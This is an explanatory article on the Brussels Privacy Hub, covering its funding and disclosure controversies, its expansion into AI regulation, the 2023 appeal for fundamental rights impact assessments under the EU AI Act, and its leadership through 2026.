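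There are some grounds for suspicion at the Hub. The 2014 brochure offered sponsors input, and people from Google, SAP and MasterCard sat on the advisory board. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *BPH Newsletter* (2016) included two papers by Kuner, one on "data nationalism" and one on the EU court's search engine judgment, both close to Google's interests. But Kuner was a specialist in international data flows, and the judgment was among the most important in his field, so he would almost certainly have written about it without Google's money.

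The Hub also took up subjects that Google might have preferred to avoid. Future of Privacy Forum's *How to Support the Brussels Privacy Symposium* invited companies to sponsor a 2019 event on data protection and competition law. Two years earlier, the Commission had fined Google a record $2.7 billion in a competition case. Michael Veale, a law lecturer at University College London, would probably not find this conclusive. He told the New Statesman that companies can benefit when academics dwell on a subject's complications and make settled points seem uncertain. He may be right about some institutes, but if his argument is taken too far it can't be tested, because avoiding a subject and discussing it would both count as signs of influence. A list of the projects the Hub considered and turned down would be better evidence than the topics of its events.

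### What VUB and the Hub disclosed

The magazine's strongest criticism was about the missing disclosures. The Hub disclosed Google's support on the governance page of its own separate site, but a reader who looked up Kuner on VUB's website would not have seen it there. Kuner explained that his profile and the chair's page named no funders because the money came from a range of sources, which is hardly a reason to leave them all out. LSTS had another chair, on fundamental rights and digital technology, and its holder's VUB profile, *Joris Van Hoboken*, states that Microsoft supported it.

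VUB promised to post more information, but it does not seem to have added any to its page for Kuner's chair, where it was most needed. In May 2026 the page's text still named no partner or funder, and it still presented Kuner as the holder, although he had left the university by 2023. The names of some image files on the page begin with "2022", so VUB probably redesigned the page after making the promise. The Hub's own statement about Google is on its old website, which it replaced on 18 May 2022 and keeps only as an archive, so that site cannot show who has given money since.

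## New directors and the widening to artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

On its old governance page, the Brussels Privacy Hub describes data protection and privacy as its exclusive subject. It never formally dropped that description, but its work on artificial intelligence grew steadily from 2017. The Hub first took up AI as a privacy problem rather than as a field of its own. In a January 2016 newsletter, it listed "privacy challenges posed by new technologies" among its main interests. A later version of the list, on the Hub's archived website, adds only AI and machine learning as examples of those technologies.

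### AI under the founders

The Hub's first large event on artificial intelligence was the second Brussels Privacy Symposium, "AI Ethics: The Privacy Challenge", on 6 November 2017. According to the Hub's news archive, the symposium was fully booked weeks in advance and more than 100 people came. The speakers' fields ranged from computer engineering to airport security. Later that month, Kuner lectured in Tokyo on the GDPR and the "Artificial Intelligence Society".

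In October 2018 the Hub and the Future of Privacy Forum started a series of free classes on new technologies for regulators, policymakers and legislators. In the first, on AI, Oliver Grau, who worked at Intel and the University of Surrey, and Swati Gupta of the Georgia Institute of Technology explained how machine learning works and how to find bias in a system's data, model and variables. Officials needed this teaching to write rules for AI. One of their teachers worked for a large chip company, although the class covered the technology and not how to regulate it.

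Bias came up again that December, when Philipp Hacker of Humboldt University in Berlin presented an article on algorithmic discrimination at one of the Hub's Meet the Author debates. At a two-day workshop on AI in humanitarian work in April 2019, aid organisations, regulators and technical experts discussed biased systems, poor data and decisions that nobody can explain. Some of the difficulties were familiar from data protection law, such as the conflict between machine learning's frequent need for a lot of data and the legal requirement to collect no more than necessary. The workshop helped to prepare the AI chapter in the 2020 edition of the Red Cross handbook.

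By then, well before the Hub changed directors, the founders were already widening their writing to AI questions that had little to do with personal data. In a November 2020 blog post, De Hert and Vagelis Papakonstantinou argued that the European Parliament had been wrong to refuse legal personality to AI.

### Where data protection law runs out

Most AI systems that help make decisions about people process personal data, which brings them under the GDPR. A bank that trains a lending model on its customers' records and then uses it to assess new applicants needs a legal basis for both steps, and it has to tell people how it uses their data. If the model makes the decision alone, the applicant can usually ask for a human to review it.

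The GDPR deals less well with discrimination. It restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, and requires organisations to process data fairly. But the bank's model might reject applicants from certain postcodes and so disadvantage an ethnic minority without using any data on ethnicity. An applicant who asks to see her file may find everything in it correct. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants, and the GDPR gives her no right to see the other files.

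Anti-discrimination law fills part of this gap, but it mainly protects people on listed grounds such as sex, ethnicity and disability. An algorithm can also disadvantage people who share a combination of traits that no law mentions. Monique Mann, a visiting scholar, and Tobias Matzner wrote a working paper for the Hub in January 2020 on the limits of both kinds of law in dealing with such "emergent discrimination".

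The European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Act, in April 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and leaves most other uses largely alone. The Commission justified much of this by the need to protect fundamental rights, including privacy and equal treatment, so a centre that worked on the GDPR had strong reason to study it.

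### Malgieri replaces De Hert

On 8 September 2021 the Hub announced that De Hert would step down as co-director from October, because he had become vice-dean of the law faculty and the Hub wanted to prepare for the future. He remained a core member. Gianclaudio Malgieri replaced him as co-director alongside Kuner. Kuner said that he was preparing to retire and that Malgieri would help with the move to "a new generation of leadership". The announcement came two months after the New Statesman's article on Google's money, but this was probably a coincidence, since the article was mainly about Kuner, who stayed on as co-director.

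Malgieri had studied law in Pisa and written his doctorate at LSTS, and he had helped with the Hub's training, events and research since 2016. But his main job was as an associate professor at EDHEC, a business school in Lille, and at VUB he was a guest professor. Replacing De Hert with him probably reduced the Hub's influence within the university.

Malgieri's best-known subject is vulnerability. Much of data protection law relies on people to read notices, give or refuse consent and complain when something goes wrong. A child, a patient or an asylum seeker may be unable to do this, or may have too much to lose by trying. Oxford University Press published his book on the problem, *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law*, in 2023. He later moved to Leiden University and then to a chair at Maastricht University. The university's *Gianclaudio Malgieri appointed Professor of AI, Data Governance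 and Fundamental Rights* lists vulnerability and imbalances of power among the themes he will work on there. He also leads a project on the resilience of online societies from 2026 to 2028, according to the university's *Our experts*.

### The first months under Malgieri

The first symposium after the handover, on 16 November 2021, was about AI regulation. Malgieri moderated the opening panel, which included Brando Benifei, the MEP who was helping to steer the AI Act through Parliament, and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI. Other speakers discussed whether the EU should ban some uses of AI, an idea that Malgieri and the American law professor Frank Pasquale had written about in the New York Times. More than 560 people registered, over five times the attendance in 2017, but the 2021 event was online, so signing up took little effort.

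On 6 December the Hub published a report on compromise changes to the AI Act that Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, had put forward about a week earlier. The Hub said the changes had "lights and shadows, but also some gaps". Later that month Muhammed Demircan, the managing director, gave an online talk on the draft Act that covered facial recognition and the overlap with the GDPR.

The Hub held events on explaining AI decisions and on "data sustainability" in January and February 2022. It then announced an International Observatory on Vulnerable Individuals in Data Protection, which it planned to launch at the opening panel of the CPDP conference on 22 May. The observatory was to bring together academics, activists, companies and public institutions to discuss who counts as vulnerable and how to protect them. The project grew out of Malgieri's research on vulnerability, which the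 panel applied to AI.

### The 2023 appeal

By the summer of 2023 the AI Act had reached its final negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament wanted to require organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using a high-risk AI system. The assessment would identify whom the system might harm and how. The Commission's 2021 proposal had not required this.

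The Hub feared that the negotiators would weaken Parliament's version. In its *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, the Hub and more than 100 academics asked the negotiators to keep the assessment in the Act. Holistic AI's *EU AI Act* dates the appeal to 12 September 2023 and counts over 110 signatories. By 27 September there were more than 150, according to the Italian news agency ANSA. DPIAlab reported that Niels van Dijk, the director of VUB's impact assessment lab, was one of them.

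The signatories wanted a mandatory assessment for public and private institutions alike, and they attached four demands to it:

- clear parameters for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights
- public summaries of the results
- participation by the people affected, especially vulnerable people
- a role for independent public authorities in the assessments or in audits

The third demand is close to Malgieri's research. It isn't entirely clear which AI systems the signatories wanted the duty to cover. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, understood them to mean all AI systems. The Brussels Privacy Hub pointed out when it announced the appeal that Parliament's text covered only high-risk systems, but the signatories asked the negotiators to "strengthen" that text as well as adopt it.

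The appeal was in tension with Kuner's 2014 promise to avoid lobbying. Nine years later, the Hub was asking lawmakers to choose one institution's text over the others' in the middle of a negotiation. The appeal differed from ordinary lobbying because it was public and signed, and the signatories were not acting for a client. It would also have given companies more work, which was unlikely to please corporate donors. But a Council official who preferred a lighter duty would have had good reason to see the Hub as an opponent on this issue rather than a neutral platform.

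The Hub also had a personal link to Parliament's side through Vincenzo Tiani, who coordinates its programme and communications. He advised Benifei's office on AI from 2022 to 2024, according to his Future of Privacy Forum biography. There is no sign that Benifei's office had any part in the appeal, and many academics supported the FRIA for their own reasons. Still, the Hub had promised to be transparent and should make a connection like this easy to find.

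### What the AI Act ended up requiring

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 27 contains the FRIA.

| What the signatories wanted | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A duty for public and private institutions | Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out an assessment for most high-risk uses. Other companies must do so only for credit scoring and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. |
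| Clear parameters | An assessment must cover six points, including who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm and the arrangements for human oversight. The EU's AI Office has to provide a template. |
| Public summaries | Public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Companies have no general duty to publish one. |
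| Participation by affected people | Article 27 does not require it. The Act's preamble, which is not binding, suggests involving them where appropriate. |
| Independent authorities | Organisations must normally send their results to a market surveillance authority, but they do not need its approval. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents. |

The signatories got the assessment, but without much of what they had wanted with it. They had feared that the negotiators would water down Parliament's text, and the negotiators did. The biggest loss was in the private sector. A company that uses AI to sort job applications is using a high-risk system, but under Article 27 it must assess the effect on applicants' rights only if it provides a public service. The signatories did best on the parameters, although Article 27 lists what an assessment must describe and sets no test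 that a system can fail.

It is impossible to say how much the appeal contributed to Article 27. Parliament had already voted for an assessment, and the Hub was one of many groups defending it. On 28 September 2023 more than sixty organisations, including Amnesty International and EDRi, sent the negotiators their own letter (Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*). Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* contains much the same demands as the Hub's appeal, including publication and the involvement of affected people. The negotiators already knew of the demand, though the academics may have made it look less partisan.

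Article 27 is also directly linked to the Hub's original field. The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment when it plans to use personal data in a risky way. Under Article 27, the organisation can rely on that assessment for the points it covers and add only what is missing.

Article 27 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would postpone the rules on high-risk AI, including Article 27, until supporting standards were ready. Under that proposal, the latest possible date for the uses Article 27 covers was 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council could change both the date and the wording. The Hub's 2026 programmes discuss the Omnibus but do not mention Article 27. Readers can check whether the duty applies yet in the current consolidated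 text of the Act.

### AI as one law among many

The Hub's 2022 Summer Academy dealt with five new or proposed EU laws, one each day, starting with the AI Act (Brussels Privacy Hub's *Summer Academy for Global Privacy Law 2022*). Mireille Hildebrandt of VUB, a campaigner from Access Now and an official from the European Data Protection Supervisor's office taught the first day. The other days covered cybersecurity, competition in digital markets, data sharing and online platforms. In June 2023 the academy's theme was how to govern data "in the Age of Analytics and AI", according to Yi, a doctoral researcher who took part.

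For its 2025 course, "Disruptive Tech Era", the Brussels Privacy Hub described EU digital law as a set of layers, with the GDPR at the bottom and the AI Act among those above it. Participants studied how the layers reinforce or contradict each other, and how regulators deal with the conflicts. By then EU lawmakers were under heavy pressure to slow down. The 2026 course, "Beyond the Omnibus", held from 29 June to 3 July, was about how the EU's simplification plans were reshaping these laws.

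The symposium also turned towards AI. The 2024 edition covered how to fit the AI Act into the EU's other rules on data, and the Future of Privacy Forum listed workshops on whether people should be able to consent to ChatGPT and on the right to an explanation under both the GDPR and the AI Act. In October 2026 the theme was the next decade of data protection. One panel discussed proposals to change what counts as personal data and how organisations may use sensitive data, and the organisers linked both debates to the needs of AI developers. AI, which the Hub had taken up in 2017 as a new problem for data protection law, had by then become one of the main reasons for rewriting that law.

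### Who leads the Hub in 2026

Kuner left VUB and the Hub in 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, where he is now a senior fellow. He retired only from the university and still works for Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon became co-director the same year (University of Southampton). The dates suggest she took over from him. She held a chair in information technology law at Southampton until 2022, and spent six years at the data company Immuta, where she led a team working on the legal side of data analysis and AI. She also edited the journal *Computer Law and Security Review*, of which Malgieri is managing editor.

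The other co-director in 2026 is Barbara Lazarotto, a postdoctoral researcher at VUB. The programme for the October 2026 symposium lists both women as co-directors, and LSTS's *Barbara da Rosa Lazarotto* confirms her title. Malgieri is now honorary director, which probably means he does not help run the Hub day to day. The exact date when Lazarotto succeeded him is unclear. She was due to defend her doctoral thesis on 5 May 2026. It examines how the GDPR fits with two newer EU laws on data sharing, and her supervisors were De Hert and González Fuster (Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Regulatory Coherence or Misalignment in EU Data Law* (2026)).

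Demircan was still managing director in April 2022. The October 2026 symposium programme lists Tiani as a coordinator but no managing director, so the post may be vacant, or the Hub may have abolished it.

Several web pages still list outdated positions. The archived governance page lists De Hert on the board of directors, and the Brussels Privacy Hub's archived members' page lists Kuner and Malgieri as co-directors. The LSTS page *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon* correctly states her current role at the Hub but still places her at Immuta, which she has left.

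Lazarotto is also executive director of CPDP. The Hub and CPDP jointly held the conference's opening night on 19 May 2026 (CPDP's *Tuesday 19 May I Opening Night & Pre-events*). Stalla-Bourdillon discussed data transfers, digital sovereignty and protecting children online with a French member of parliament. A technology executive and an artist then talked about start-up culture and attempts to regulate AI.
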